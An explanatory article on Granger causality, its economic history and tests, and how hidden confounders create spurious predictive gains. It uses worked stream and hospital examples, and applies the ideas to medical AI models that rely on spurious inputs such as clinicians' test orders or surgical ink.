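# Granger causality as a test of which inputs an AI model depends on, and the problem of hidden confounders

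## What does it mean for a model's decision to depend on an input?

Granger causality defines cause in terms of forecasting. One series of measurements Granger-causes another if its past improves forecasts of the other beyond what is possible with all the other information. The economist Clive Granger devised the definition for economic data, where experiments are rarely possible. Since 2018, some machine-learning researchers have adapted it to score the inputs of neural networks, hoping to learn which ones a network's output depends on. A well-known weakness of the definition is that if something unmeasured drives both series, the first can improve forecasts of the second without affecting it. People use "depends on" in two different senses, and how much this weakness matters for an AI model varies with the sense.

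### A model is a function

A trained model is a fixed function f(x₁, …, xₙ) that takes a list of numbers, the inputs, and returns another number, the output. A fairly simple example is the Epic sepsis model, which many US hospitals run to get early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), the model takes data from a patient's electronic record every 20 minutes and computes a score between 0 and 100. This score is the output, and at the University of Michigan's hospital a score of six or more sets off an alert. The target, the real-world quantity the developers wanted to predict, is whether the patient later develops sepsis.

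Developers choose the general form of such a rule, with adjustable numbers in it, and a training procedure tunes those numbers on past cases until the outputs are as close as possible to the known targets. The loss, or prediction error, measures how close they are. For numerical targets, it is often the average squared difference between output and target. The loss does not favour causes over other predictors, so anything in the record that correlates with the target can lower the error, and training will tend to give it weight. Mathias Unberath, who works on medical AI at Johns Hopkins University, complained in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* that developers have "zero control over what the model uses". That overstates it a little, since developers choose which inputs to offer, though not the weights.

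A model depends on an input if changing that input, with the others held fixed, changes the output for at least some cases. For example, temperature could affect the output for old patients but not for young ones. The output can also change without changing the decision. The same change in one input might raise one patient's sepsis score from 2 to 4 without triggering an alert, and raise another's from 5 to 7 and trigger one.

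### The model and the world

Suppose that one input to a hospital's model is the number of tests that doctors have ordered for a patient. Someone who asks whether this number "matters" could be asking either of these:

1. Does changing the input change the model's output?
2. Does changing the feature in the world change the target?

Whether a model's output depends on an input is a question about software, and an engineer with access to the model can answer it by changing the input's value and running the model again. Finding out whether more tests change what happens to patients requires ordering more tests for actual patients and observing the results, or finding data that can stand in for that experiment. The feature is the property of the patient, and the input is the copy of it that reaches the model. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum,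 2019) bases its account of how to score inputs on this distinction.

The two answers can differ because observing patients who happened to get many tests is different from intervening, which means setting the number of tests to a chosen value and leaving the rest of the system as it was. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. If W is the number of tests and R is the length of stay, E[R | W = w] is the average stay among patients who happened to get w tests, and E[R | do(W = w)] is the average stay after someone has set the number to w.

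The averages differ when there is a confounder, a variable that influences two others and makes them move together. *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications* gives the example of a brain-imaging study in which the patients are, on average, older than the healthy volunteers. A model trained on those images may learn the signs of age instead of the signs of disease. Researchers can record age and correct for it, but a hidden confounder is one that nobody measured. Confounders often produce spurious features, which predict the target in the training data without causing it.

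People often confuse association with causal dependence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that divide a model's prediction among its inputs, warns that most of these methods compute associations and that readers who interpret the results as causal effects make mistakes in high-stakes settings.

### Tests and length of stay

A small invented hospital makes the difference exact. Each patient has a severity of illness S, which nobody records. Sicker patients get more tests and stay longer:

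W = S + e₁

R = S + e₂

W is the number of tests, R is the length of stay, and e₁ and e₂ are noise, such as the habits of the doctor on duty (e₁) and the patient's wait for a ride home (e₂). All the quantities are departures from the average, so W = 0 means the patient had the average number of tests. S, e₁ and e₂ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so no nonlinear forecast does better than the best linear one.

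A developer wants to forecast R and has only W to go on. The forecast will have the form aW, and training picks the a that minimises the average squared error. Since W and R each have variance 2, and their covariance is 1 (the variance of the S they share), that error is

E[(R − aW)²] = 2 − 2a + 2a².

The minimum is at a = 0.5, where the error is 1.5. Without W, the best forecast for every patient would be 0, with an error of 2, so the predictive gain from W is 0.5. This slope makes sense because when a patient has two more tests than average, the best guess is that one reflects severity and the other is noise, and one unit of severity adds one unit to the stay.

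The model depends on W. Its output is 0.5W, so raising W by 2 raises the forecast by 1 for every patient.

Extra tests do not lengthen the stay, because W does not appear in the equation for R. Suppose the hospital orders four tests above the average for every patient, whatever their condition, so that W is always 4. Severity and e₂ have not changed, so the average stay is still 0. In Pearl's notation, E[R | W = 4] = 2 but E[R | do(W = 4)] = 0. The model forecasts a stay of 2 for every patient, and its average squared error rises from 1.5 to 6, which is three times the error of ignoring tests.

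An outcome can also have causes that the model does not depend on. If short staffing delayed discharges, staffing would be a cause of long stays, but a model with no input for staffing, or with a weight of zero on that input, would not depend on it.

Real hospital records do carry this kind of signal, because a test order reflects the judgment of a doctor who has seen the patient. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 272 common laboratory tests among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, the presence of an order was associated with the odds of surviving three years, regardless of the result. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did.

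The Epic sepsis model may have picked up such traces. Kamran and colleagues studied 77,582 hospitalisations, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They measured accuracy as the probability that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Accuracy was 0.62 for scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. But in 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had already ordered a blood culture, a lactate measurement, antibiotics or fluids before the criteria were met. When the researchers kept only scores from before the first such order, accuracy fell to 0.47. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspects that the model's data encode the clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

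It is reasonable to suspect that the Epic model depends on clinicians' orders, but earlier scores are also based on less data, which could explain some of the drop. A comparison model with no access to orders dropped as well, from 0.60 to 0.51, so a good part of the Epic model's drop may have nothing to do with orders. Nobody in this study changed an order in the input to see whether the score changed, so dependence on orders is inferred from how well the scores predict at different times.

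### Who needs to know

The law sometimes requires an explanation of how a model's decision was made. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too poor. In its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union stated that she was entitled to an explanation of how the decision came about. One suitable form would be to tell her how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. The court held in the judgment itself that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court's suggestion is very nearly the definition of model dependence, and it leaves aside causation in the world. If such a score depended on the customer's address, moving house could raise it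 without making her any better able to pay.

A hospital manager who wants shorter stays, by contrast, needs to know what causes long stays in the world. In the invented hospital, she might correctly find the 0.5 in the model but misread it as the effect of a test on a patient's actual stay, and so cut two tests per patient. The average forecast would drop by one unit, but patients would stay as long as before.

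Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, similarly argue that the right way to score inputs depends on the application, contrasting credit risk with biological discovery. But their "true to the data" scores still describe associations, so they would not be enough for a biologist looking for causes.

Developers and regulators of medical AI tend to need both answers, because a model that depends on a spurious feature can fail at a new hospital, and ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal the problem beforehand. For example, if one of the scanners used to digitise tissue samples happened to handle most of the severe cases, a model can learn to recognise the scanner. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a study protocol for an AI system that grades prostate biopsies, notes that the results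 will look too good if the validation data contain the same coincidence, and that the model will do badly on data without it.

One response is to search the data before training a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly each attribute of a dataset is associated with the correct label, and how easily an algorithm can recover that attribute from the data a model would receive. In a collection of 25,331 skin images labelled malignant or benign, the year of collection and the height and width of the original image ranked highest, above the patient's age and sex. These attributes probably stand in for the camera or the clinic. An audit like this can show where a model could go wrong, but not that any particular model did, because it examines only the dataset.

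There is direct evidence of such dependence for one skin-cancer model. Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole with a violet surgical marker. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether the ink affects a neural network that was trained on more than 120,000 images and already sold in Europe as a medical device. The researchers photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, before and after marking them. The network gave higher melanoma scores with the ink. It correctly cleared 84.1% of the 107 benign moles without ink but only 45.8% with it, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58. It caught 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it.

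This is strong evidence because the researchers intervened, changing the ink and keeping the moles the same. Sicker patients or a different clinic are therefore unlikely to explain the rise in scores, and the model's output depends on the ink. The ink is a spurious feature because it does not turn a benign mole into a melanoma. The study suggests that the network may have learned the association because markings were more common in the melanoma images used for training. The results from cropped images are harder to interpret. When the researchers cropped the images down to the mole, the network correctly classified 97.2% of the benign ones as benign, a higher share than with unmarked skin. Cropping must therefore have removed something else that had been causing false alarms.

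Few auditors have access to the patients. Many have only records of past cases, which they can use to check whether a feature improves a prediction. Granger's definition uses this kind of evidence. What can such a test establish about whether a model depends on an input, and about whether the feature behind that input affects the target?

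## What did Granger define, and how do economists test it?

Economists often have two time series that move together but no clear way to tell which one drives the other, or whether the influence runs both ways. In *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, Granger (1969) proposed determining the direction by comparing forecasts. He traced the idea to a suggestion by the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

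### The definition

Take two quarterly series, such as a country's national income X and its money supply Y. Let U stand for all the information in the universe up to the previous quarter, and U − Y for the same information without the history of Y. Each body of information allows a best forecast of this quarter's X, meaning the unbiased forecast with the smallest average squared error. Write σ²(X | U) for the variance of that forecast's errors. By Granger's definition, Y causes X if

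σ²(X | U) < σ²(X | U − Y).

Y Granger-causes X if someone who knew the whole past would forecast X better than someone who knew everything in the past except Y's history. The predictive gain from Y is the difference between the variances of their forecast errors.

Granger's definition has a direction because it depends on time order. He assumed that the future cannot cause the past, so only earlier values count as possible causes. Past values of money may improve forecasts of income even if past values of income do not improve forecasts of money. The correlation between money and income in the same quarter has no such direction. When each series improves forecasts of the other, Granger called it feedback. Infrequent measurements can hide the direction. If money affected income one quarter later, but statisticians recorded both only every half-year, the effect could look instantaneous.

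Y must also contain information that no other series has, because the forecaster without Y still knows everything else. Suppose two offices publish identical figures for the money supply. Dropping either series leaves the forecast of income as good as before, so neither series causes income by this definition, though dropping both might make the forecast much worse. Granger mentioned that the definition could be extended to let a group of series count as a cause, but he did not pursue the idea. In a similar example Granger gave, two series carried equal information about a third, which was the real cause, and he proposed including the third series in the data.

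Under Granger's definition, nothing can cause a series that its own past predicts perfectly. If X rises by exactly 3 every quarter, its last value plus 3 is a perfect forecast, so no other series can improve on it, even one that really does produce the rise. Granger conceded that this might seem contrary to common sense, but he found it difficult to think of a testable definition that would cover such cases.

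### A version economists can test

Granger's definition requires all the information in the universe, a requirement he called "completely unreal". To make the definition testable, he replaced that information with a chosen set of series, D. He also restricted the forecasts to linear ones, which add up past values with fixed weights, because the best possible forecast may be nonlinear in complicated ways. He kept error variance as the measure of accuracy but admitted that another measure might lead to a different conclusion. He called this restricted version "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D". The test's result therefore depends on D, and Granger warned that leaving out a series that drives both X and Y could produce "spurious causality".

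If D contains only X and Y, the forecasting equation for X is

Xₜ = a₁Xₜ₋₁ + … + aₘXₜ₋ₘ + b₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + bₘYₜ₋ₘ + εₜ,

where m is the number of past values, or lags, and εₜ is the part of X that the equation fails to predict. A second equation of the same kind forecasts Y. Y Granger-causes X if at least one of the b's is not zero.

With real data, the estimated b's are practically never exactly zero. Adding past values of Y also lowers the error on the data used for fitting, even if Y is worthless, because the extra weights can match some of the noise. Economists therefore use an F test to check whether the error falls by more than noise would explain. They fit a reduced model without Y and a full model with it, and add up the squared errors (SSE) of each. Sarker (1990), in *Testing Causality in Economics*, a review of the field, gives the formula as

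F = [(SSE_reduced − SSE_full) / M] / [SSE_full / (T − P)].

M is the number of lags of Y, T is the number of observations, and P is the number of parameters in the full model.

Suppose that a researcher has 100 observations. The reduced model forecasts X from a constant and the last two values of X, so it has three parameters, and its squared errors add up to 200. The full model adds the last two values of Y, which makes five parameters, and its squared errors add up to 150. Then

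F = (50 / 2) / (150 / 95) ≈ 15.8.

The two added parameters removed an average of 25 units of squared error each. The denominator of F, about 1.6, estimates the noise variance, which is roughly how much squared error a useless parameter would remove by chance. F is therefore about 16, meaning that Y's past removed about 16 times as much error as chance would. If Y's past were useless, F would exceed 3.1 in only about 5% of samples, so the researcher can reject the hypothesis that Y does not Granger-cause X. To test the other direction, she swaps X and Y and repeats the procedure.

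A high F is evidence of some predictive gain, but it does not measure the gain's size. In this example, Y's past cuts the squared error by a quarter. With 1,000 observations and squared errors of 2,000 and 1,960, F would still be about 10.2, even though Y's past would cut the squared error by only 2%.

The test also needs errors that are uncorrelated from one period to the next, and the economist has to choose the number of lags. Sarker tabulated 34 applied studies in economics and agricultural economics and found that 31 used arbitrarily chosen lags. The result can change with the number of lags or the form of the equation. Sarker cites an analysis of US data on GNP (gross national product), money and wages in which a different transformation of the data reversed the direction of causality for some pairs of series.

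### Money and income

The best-known early application concerned a dispute over whether changes in the money supply cause changes in income. According to Econlib's *Biography of Christopher Sims*, Milton Friedman argued that they do, and noted that money often rises first. James Tobin and other Keynesians replied that people hold more money when they expect their income to rise, so money could rise first and still be the effect.

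In 1972 the economist Christopher Sims studied this question using US data on the money supply and GNP from 1947 to 1969. Sims's test, as Sarker describes it, differs in form from Granger's. He regressed GNP on past, current and future values of money. Future money cannot affect today's GNP, but if GNP affects money, later values of money will partly reflect today's GNP and so help to explain it statistically. If the coefficients on future money are all zero, GNP does not Granger-cause money. Sims included eight past values and four future ones, and tested the four future coefficients jointly with an F test. Before running the regression, he took logarithms of the data. To remove the correlation between successive errors, he then subtracted 1.5 times the previous value from each value and added 0.5625 times the one before that.

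Sims found that causality ran one way, from money to GNP. This favoured Friedman but did not answer Tobin's objection, since money that people hold in expectation of income would also help to forecast income. In a passage that Mises Wire's *Granger Causality* quotes, Sims acknowledged that his method rests on "a sophisticated version of the post hoc ergo propter hoc principle" (after this, therefore because of this), which logic textbooks teach as a fallacy.

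The finding did not hold up well in later studies either. In Sarker's review, a British study found weak evidence that income drove money, and a Canadian study found no consistent one-way effect of money on GNP. Another study applied two tests to US data from 1947 to 1977. Sims's test again showed money driving income, but a test that correlates the unpredictable parts of the two series showed no clear pattern. Sims's transformation was also suspect. When other researchers applied it to monthly US data for money, wages and prices, it failed to remove the correlation between errors from any of the three series.

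Adding more variables did not settle the matter. Sims, in *Comparison of Interwar and Postwar Cycles*, used monthly data on production, prices and money, and found that money was still causally prior in Granger's sense both between the world wars and after the second. But according to *Interpreting the Evidence on Money Income Causality*, researchers who also included interest rates reached "disconcertingly different conclusions" using postwar US data, even though their tests differed only slightly. Two decades of testing seem to have done little to resolve the original dispute.

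### Beyond linear forecasts

Sims proved that his definition and Granger's are equivalent when all the forecasts are linear. Linear forecasts suit GNP, but they are a poor fit for yes-or-no data, such as whether a person has a job. Chamberlain (1982), in *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality*, therefore replaced them with conditional independence. On this version, Y does not cause X if

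P(Xₜ₊₁ | past X, past Y) = P(Xₜ₊₁ | past X),

where "past" includes the current value. Once the past of X is known, the past of Y must not change the probability of any value of X, whereas the original definition looks only at the error of the best forecast.

The two definitions are then no longer equivalent. Chamberlain's 1981 working-paper version gives a counterexample in which y₁ and y₂ are fair coin tosses, each scored as +1 or −1, and x₃ is their product. Knowing one toss gives no information about x₃, but knowing both determines it. By the extended Granger definition, y causes x. A direct translation of Sims's definition misses this because it compares x₃ with one toss at a time. Chamberlain restored the equivalence by also accounting for the past of y in Sims's version and by assuming that the influence of the distant past fades.

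An ordinary linear test would also miss the coins, because x₃ is uncorrelated with each of them and therefore with any weighted sum of them. Linear tests can also give false positives. If the relation between X and its own past is curved, the past of Y may improve a linear forecast of X merely by helping to approximate the curve.

### Sunspots and sperm whales

In the early 1980s the economists Sheehan and Grieves reported that US GNP Granger-causes sunspots. Ziemer and Collins (1984), in *Granger Causality and U.S. Crop and Livestock Prices*, cited their work as a reason to question the test, and looked for more such cases. They used annual data from 1921 to 1979, 59 values per series, for seven US farm prices and three series that should be unrelated to them: sunspots, the world catch of sperm whales, and US car registrations.

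Of their tests, 48 involved at least one irrelevant series. At a 10% significance level, chance alone should produce about five positive results, but they got 11. The whale catch Granger-caused beef prices, and beef prices Granger-caused sunspots. In six of the 11 cases, car registrations Granger-caused a farm price. When the researchers added five more lags wherever the data allowed, the count fell to five, about what chance would produce, though the link from the whale catch to beef prices became stronger.

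Trends probably explain some of these results. The F test assumes that each series is stationary, which roughly means that it varies around a fixed average, and GNP does not. In 1974 Granger and Paul Newbold showed that pairs of nonstationary series often have highly significant correlations even when they have no causal connection. Econlib's *Clive W. J. Granger*, by the economist Kevin Hoover, gives the example of the US federal debt and deaths from AIDS between 1981 and 2000.

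The economists Bessler and Kling answered the sunspot result by checking the relation on new data. Gamber and Hudson (1984) report in *Causality Testing with Messy Data* that the relation failed to hold outside the period used to estimate it. This is a good rebuttal because Granger's definition is about forecasting, while the usual F test measures only how well an equation fits data the researcher has already used.

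In *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) had already argued for a stricter test of causality, based mainly on forecasts outside the sample. The researcher estimates both models on the earlier part of the data, uses them to forecast the later part, and compares the errors. Extra weights that only matched noise in the earlier part tend to make the later forecasts worse. Using a method of this kind, they could not reject the hypothesis that total advertising does not cause total consumer spending, but they found some evidence that spending may cause advertising.

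Some coincidences will pass even this test if researchers try enough pairs of series. In *Testing for Causality* (2001, reprinted from 1980), Granger suggested reading the results as a Bayesian would, as evidence that shifts a prior belief. Suppose a test result is 20 times as likely if Y causes X as if it does not. A reader who began with odds of one in a million that the US economy affects the sun should end with odds of about 20 in a million, while one who began with even odds that advertising raises sales should end with odds of 20 to 1.

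### Prediction and control

Granger called his relation "causality". According to Econlib, economists now always add his name, to distinguish it from causality in the sense of control. The debate over Sims's study made the difference clear. If money Granger-causes GNP, observers can use money to forecast GNP, but the Federal Reserve can't necessarily steer GNP by changing the money supply. In Pearl's notation, the Federal Reserve needs to know E[GNP | do(money = m)], but the F test uses only data in which nobody set money independently of everything else.

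Conversely, a policy instrument can be effective without Granger-causing the thing it controls. In *Granger Causality and Policy Ineffectiveness*, Buiter gives examples in which a government sets an instrument by a rule that responds to the state of the economy. The instrument works, but its past values do not improve forecasts of the target.

A thermostat shows how this is possible. Let T be the temperature of a room compared with the desired level, H the heating and C the cold outside, with

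Tₜ = Hₜ₋₁ − Cₜ₋₁ + eₜ,

where e is unpredictable noise. A perfect thermostat sets H equal to C at every moment, so T is always just e. The past of the heating is then useless for forecasting the temperature, and H does not Granger-cause T. Yet anyone who turned the heating up by two units would make the room two degrees warmer. If the thermostat sometimes made random mistakes, each mistake would amount to a small experiment, and the past of H would become useful again. The test can therefore miss a real cause when a rule adjusts it too well.

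It can also miss a cause that works through an intermediate step. Renault and Dufour (1998), in *Short Run and Long Run Causality in Time Series*, note that Granger causality typically concerns forecasts one period ahead. Suppose that money affects interest rates one quarter later, and interest rates affect income one quarter after that. For someone who knows this quarter's interest rate, money adds nothing to a forecast of next quarter's income, so money does not Granger-cause income one quarter ahead, though it would if interest rates were left out of D. Even with interest rates in D, money improves a forecast two quarters ahead. The economist Helmut Lütkepohl proposed in 1993 that one series should count as non-causal for another only if it does not improve forecasts at any distance.

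In his 1980 essay, Granger defended the use of the word "causality" with a thought experiment. Suppose that X and Y are the only two variables in the universe, that they are strongly correlated, and that "God, or an acceptable substitute" reveals that X does not cause Y. It would then be reasonable to conclude that Y causes X. A correlation can therefore support a causal conclusion if something else is known, even though textbooks warn that it gives no information about causation. For time series, part of this extra knowledge comes from assuming that the future cannot cause the past. The condition that there are no other variables is harder to meet.

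The econometrician David Hendry thinks this condition prevents the usual test from establishing causality. In *Granger Causality* (2017), he accepts that the original definition is coherent but points out that nobody could apply it, since nobody could know that they had all the relevant information. Adding lags of a variable and checking whether they are significant, he writes, "certainly confuses correlations with causes". The test shows whether the variable is relevant within the chosen set of variables and period. Even that relevance may not last, because a change of policy can change what affects what. Under the gold standard, for example, flows of money determined interest rates, whereas under floating exchange rates, interest rates can affect flows of money.

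Hendry nevertheless counts ten areas of econometrics in which the test matters, whatever it shows about causes. One is forecasting a policy's effects. A central bank might want to forecast inflation over the next two years for a planned path of interest rates. The forecast treats the path as fixed, which is a mistake if inflation affects interest rates, because the bank will depart from its plan as inflation changes. The forecaster can check for this problem by testing whether past inflation helps to predict interest rates. The bank also needs interest rates to affect inflation, and that effect to stay the same when it changes its policy. As with the invented hospital that ordered four extra tests for every patient, a relation that held while people only observed it may no longer hold when someone acts on it.

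## Why does a hidden confounder break the test, and can the test be repaired?

If a relation between two variables breaks down when someone acts on it, a third variable may be driving both. Granger warned of spurious causality in this case. He compared it to ordinary spurious correlation, which also arises when an important variable is missing from the data. But his test also uses time order, and it is not obvious why that doesn't prevent the mistake.

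### One driver and two delays

Suppose that rain in the hills feeds two separate streams. It reaches a gauge on the first stream after one day and a gauge on the second after two. If Z is the day's rain, Y the level of the first stream and X the level of the second, then

Yₜ = Zₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Xₜ = Zₜ₋₂ + vₜ

where u and v are local noise. As in the invented hospital, all quantities are departures from the average, and Z, u and v are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Z is white noise, meaning that one day's rain gives no information about the next day's.

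A forecaster who has records of the two levels, but not of the rain, wants to predict X. The past of X is useless, because each day's level reflects a different day's rain. Without Y, the best forecast is therefore always 0, and its error variance is 2, the variance of X. But yesterday's Y contains Zₜ₋₂, the same rain that reaches the second stream today. The best forecast from it is 0.5Yₜ₋₁. The covariance of Xₜ and Yₜ₋₁ is 1 and the variance of Y is 2, so the error variance is

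2 − 1²/2 = 1.5.

The first stream, Y, Granger-causes the second, X, with a predictive gain of 0.5. X adds nothing to the prediction of Y, because the past of X contains only rain that passed the first gauge earlier. The test therefore seems to show a one-way influence of Y on X.

Y has no such influence, because it does not appear in the equation for X. If an engineer raised the first stream by 4 units, the second would not change. In Pearl's notation, E[Xₜ | Yₜ₋₁ = 4] = 2 but E[Xₜ | do(Yₜ₋₁ = 4)] = 0. Once the forecaster also has the rain records, the error falls to 1, the variance of v, and including Y does not reduce it further.

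Here the hidden confounder affects one variable before the other, so their time order does not show that the first affects the second. Similarly, butter and cheese prices both depend on the price of milk, but cheese takes longer to make, so butter prices can help forecast cheese prices without affecting them.

A larger sample does not help either. With 100 days of records and one lag of each series, F would be about 32, well above the 3.9 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 1,000 days, it would be about 330. The F test correctly detects a predictive gain, but it is a mistake to interpret that gain as causal.

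Shojaie and Fox (2021), in *Granger Causality: A Review and Recent Advances*, show how arbitrary the apparent direction of causation can be. They simulated three series in which the first drives the other two, and the second and third do not affect each other. They then left out the first series and tested the other two for Granger causality. When the first series affected the second after one step and the third after two, the second appeared to cause the third. Swapping the delays reversed the apparent direction.

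If the hidden driver is persistent, a false link can appear even when the driver reaches both variables after the same delay. Suppose that wet days tend to follow wet days and that rain reaches both streams after one day. Each stream's past is then a noisy record of recent rain, which can improve forecasts of the other stream, so the two seem to affect each other. *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (Elvira, 2026) gives a medical example in which breathing affects both heart rate and blood pressure. A researcher who records these two without breathing may find a link between them that is due to breathing.

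A missing variable can also lie on the path between two series, as interest rates might between money and income. Elvira points out that changing the first series would then still change the second, so the link is real and only appears to be direct.

### When does a predictive gain show a cause?

Granger's inference is valid under some conditions. Yuan and Shou, in *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, refer readers to a theorem that connects Granger causality with causation in the sense of intervention. Suppose that an equation generates each series from past values of the series in the system, plus fresh noise. Y is a direct cause of X if past values of Y appear in the equation for X. By the theorem, this is so exactly when

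P(Xₜ | past of all series) ≠ P(Xₜ | past of all series except Y)

for some time t. This extends Chamberlain's version of the definition, which used conditional independence, to more than two series.

The theorem requires that no series affects another within the same period. If money affected income within the quarter, and nobody could predict the money supply from one quarter to the next, last quarter's money supply would not help forecast income, so the test would miss the effect.

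It also requires the noise in different equations to be independent, which rules out hidden confounders. The streams violate this condition because the rain, when left out, becomes part of the noise in both equations.

The remaining condition, faithfulness, requires that variables be independent only when the causal structure makes them so. This excludes exact cancellations, such as the one in the perfect thermostat. It also excludes perfectly predictable series. Yuan and Shou give the example of two series that copy each other, so that Xₜ = Yₜ₋₁ and Yₜ = Xₜ₋₁. Changing either one would change the other. But Xₜ also equals Xₜ₋₂, so the past of X already gives a perfect forecast and Y cannot improve it. If the copying is slightly noisy, Y does improve the forecast, but the improvement can be very small even though the influence is strong.

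These conditions protect against different mistakes. If a researcher has measured every relevant series accurately and often enough, a predictive gain always reflects some real influence, direct or indirect. Cancellations and perfect predictability make the test miss real influences, and effects within a period can do the same. Hidden confounders are more dangerous for someone who has found a gain, because they produce gains where there is no influence.

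Measurement error can do this too, because the true values are then hidden variables. According to Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2016), the econometrician Paul Newbold showed in 1978 that measurement errors can create apparent feedback between series that had none.

### Two causal systems with the same records

The stream records could also have come from a system in which Y really does affect X. Suppose that the rain feeds only the first stream, and that a channel carries some of its water to the second:

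Xₜ = 0.5Yₜ₋₁ + wₜ

Let Y be white noise with variance 2, and let w be independent noise with variance 1.5. X then has variance 0.25 × 2 + 1.5 = 2, and its covariance with the previous day's Y is 0.5 × 2 = 1. All other covariances are zero. These values are the same as in the system with hidden rain and no channel. Since means and covariances determine a normal distribution, the two systems produce records with the same distribution.

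No test that uses only passive records of X and Y can tell these systems apart, however long the records are, but a short experiment could. If an engineer set the first stream to 4 on ten separate days, the second stream's level on the following days would average about 2 with a channel and about 0 without one. The standard error of that average would be less than 0.5.

When noise is not normally distributed, finer details of the data can sometimes distinguish such systems, but only if the researcher makes assumptions about the form of the equations. In general, repairing the test on passive records requires more than the two series. Researchers have tried adding other series, assumptions about the hidden driver, and data from places or periods in which part of the system changed.

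### Adding more series

The simplest repair is to measure the confounder and include it. Often only imperfect substitutes, or proxies, are available, such as rain gauges that each record the rain with some error. Granger's 1969 paper contains an example with two such proxies. In the letters used here, it is

Xₜ = Zₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Y₁ₜ = Zₜ + u₁ₜ

Y₂ₜ = Zₜ + u₂ₜ

where v, u₁ and u₂ are independent noise with equal variances. Z is the real cause, and Y₁ and Y₂ are noisy copies of it. Granger wrote that either copy causes X when the other is absent from the data, but that neither does when both are included, although their sum would.

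The last part is not correct for the series he specified. Let Z be white noise, and let all the variances be 1. With n independent copies of Z, the error variance of the best forecast of X is

1 + 1/(n + 1).

The first term is the unpredictable noise v, and the second is the remaining uncertainty about Z. The error is 2 with no copies, 1.5 with one and 1.33 with two. Adding either copy to the other cuts the error from 1.5 to 1.33, because averaging two readings removes some of their noise. Both copies therefore cause X by Granger's own definition. His claim is exact only if the copies are identical, including their noise, because the second then adds nothing to the first.

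His remedy was to add Z itself to the data, which works because both gains then vanish. But adding proxies for Z only makes a spurious gain smaller. In the stream example, Y is in effect one more noisy copy of the rain. Its gain is 0.5 with no rain gauges, 0.17 with one and 0.009 with nine. With 1,000 days of records, even a gain of 0.009 would give an F of about 8, well above the 5% threshold. Someone who looked only at significance would still conclude that the first stream affects the second, though the size of the gain might make them suspicious if they checked it.

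Adding the wrong series can even create a false link. Suppose that nobody measures the rain in the northern hills (N) or the southern hills (S), which are independent. A northern stream X receives northern rain after two days, and a southern stream Y receives southern rain after one. X and Y have nothing in common, so Y does not help to forecast X. Now the forecaster adds the level of a large river that receives both kinds of rain after one day:

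Rₜ = Nₜ₋₁ + Sₜ₋₁

If the river is high, either kind of rain could have caused it. The southern stream, Y, helps show how much of the water came from the south, and therefore how much came from the north. With all variances equal to 1, using the river alone to predict X cuts the error from 2 to 1.5, and adding Y cuts it to 1.33. Y now Granger-causes X only because the forecaster included the river.

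Large models also need a lot of data. An autoregression with 8 series and 4 lags has 4 × 8² = 256 coefficients, while one with 100 series and 4 lags has 40,000. Shojaie and Fox quote the economist Ben Bernanke and his co-authors, who observed in 2005 that standard models rarely used more than six to eight variables, far fewer than central banks look at. One way to fit larger models is the lasso, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and so makes many coefficients exactly zero. This works best if most of the series do not affect one another. According to Elvira, the lasso still requires every relevant driver to be among the measured series.

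### Summarising many series

Bernanke and his co-authors proposed the factor-augmented autoregression. As Shojaie and Fox describe it, this model adds a few unobserved factors to the series of interest. The factors represent movements shared by a large collection of other series. An economist can estimate them with principal components, the weighted sums that capture as much of the collection's variation as possible, and then add them to the autoregression as extra series. Alternatively, the economist can estimate the whole model at once by maximum likelihood.

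Suppose 99 series are independent noisy copies of the hidden rain. By the formula for noisy copies, their average leaves an uncertainty of only 1/100 about the rain, and the first stream's spurious gain falls to about 0.0001. The method can therefore work only if the confounder affects many of the measured series, so that it shows up in their common movement. If it affects only X and Y, the other series contain no information about it, and the false link remains.

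Elvira describes a related method by Sumanta Basu and colleagues that splits the coefficient matrix of an autoregression into two parts. The first has low rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns generate all its entries, and it accounts for hidden factors with broad effects. The second is sparse, meaning that it has few nonzero entries, and these are the remaining Granger-causal links. But in the stream example the whole matrix has a single nonzero entry, 0.5. It is therefore both sparse and of low rank, so we cannot tell from the split whether the entry comes from a channel or from the rain.

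*Partial* Granger causality also attempts to correct for hidden confounders. It uses correlations between the forecast errors of different series, on the idea that a shared disturbance should appear in several of them. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) extends the method to groups of series and describes it as providing "some measure of control" over unmeasured variables.

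### Reconstructing the confounder

A researcher can model how the confounder produced the proxies instead of averaging them. Meng (2019), in *Estimating Granger Causality with Unobserved Confounders via Deep Latent-Variable Recurrent Neural Network*, did this with a recurrent neural network, which processes a series one step at a time and carries forward a summary of the past. The model treats the confounder as a latent variable, one that is in the model but not in the data, and learns how it relates to the proxies and to the series under test. Meng then drew estimated values of the confounder from the probability distribution the model produced, and used them in the Granger test. On partly simulated data with several proxies, this worked better than using the proxies directly.

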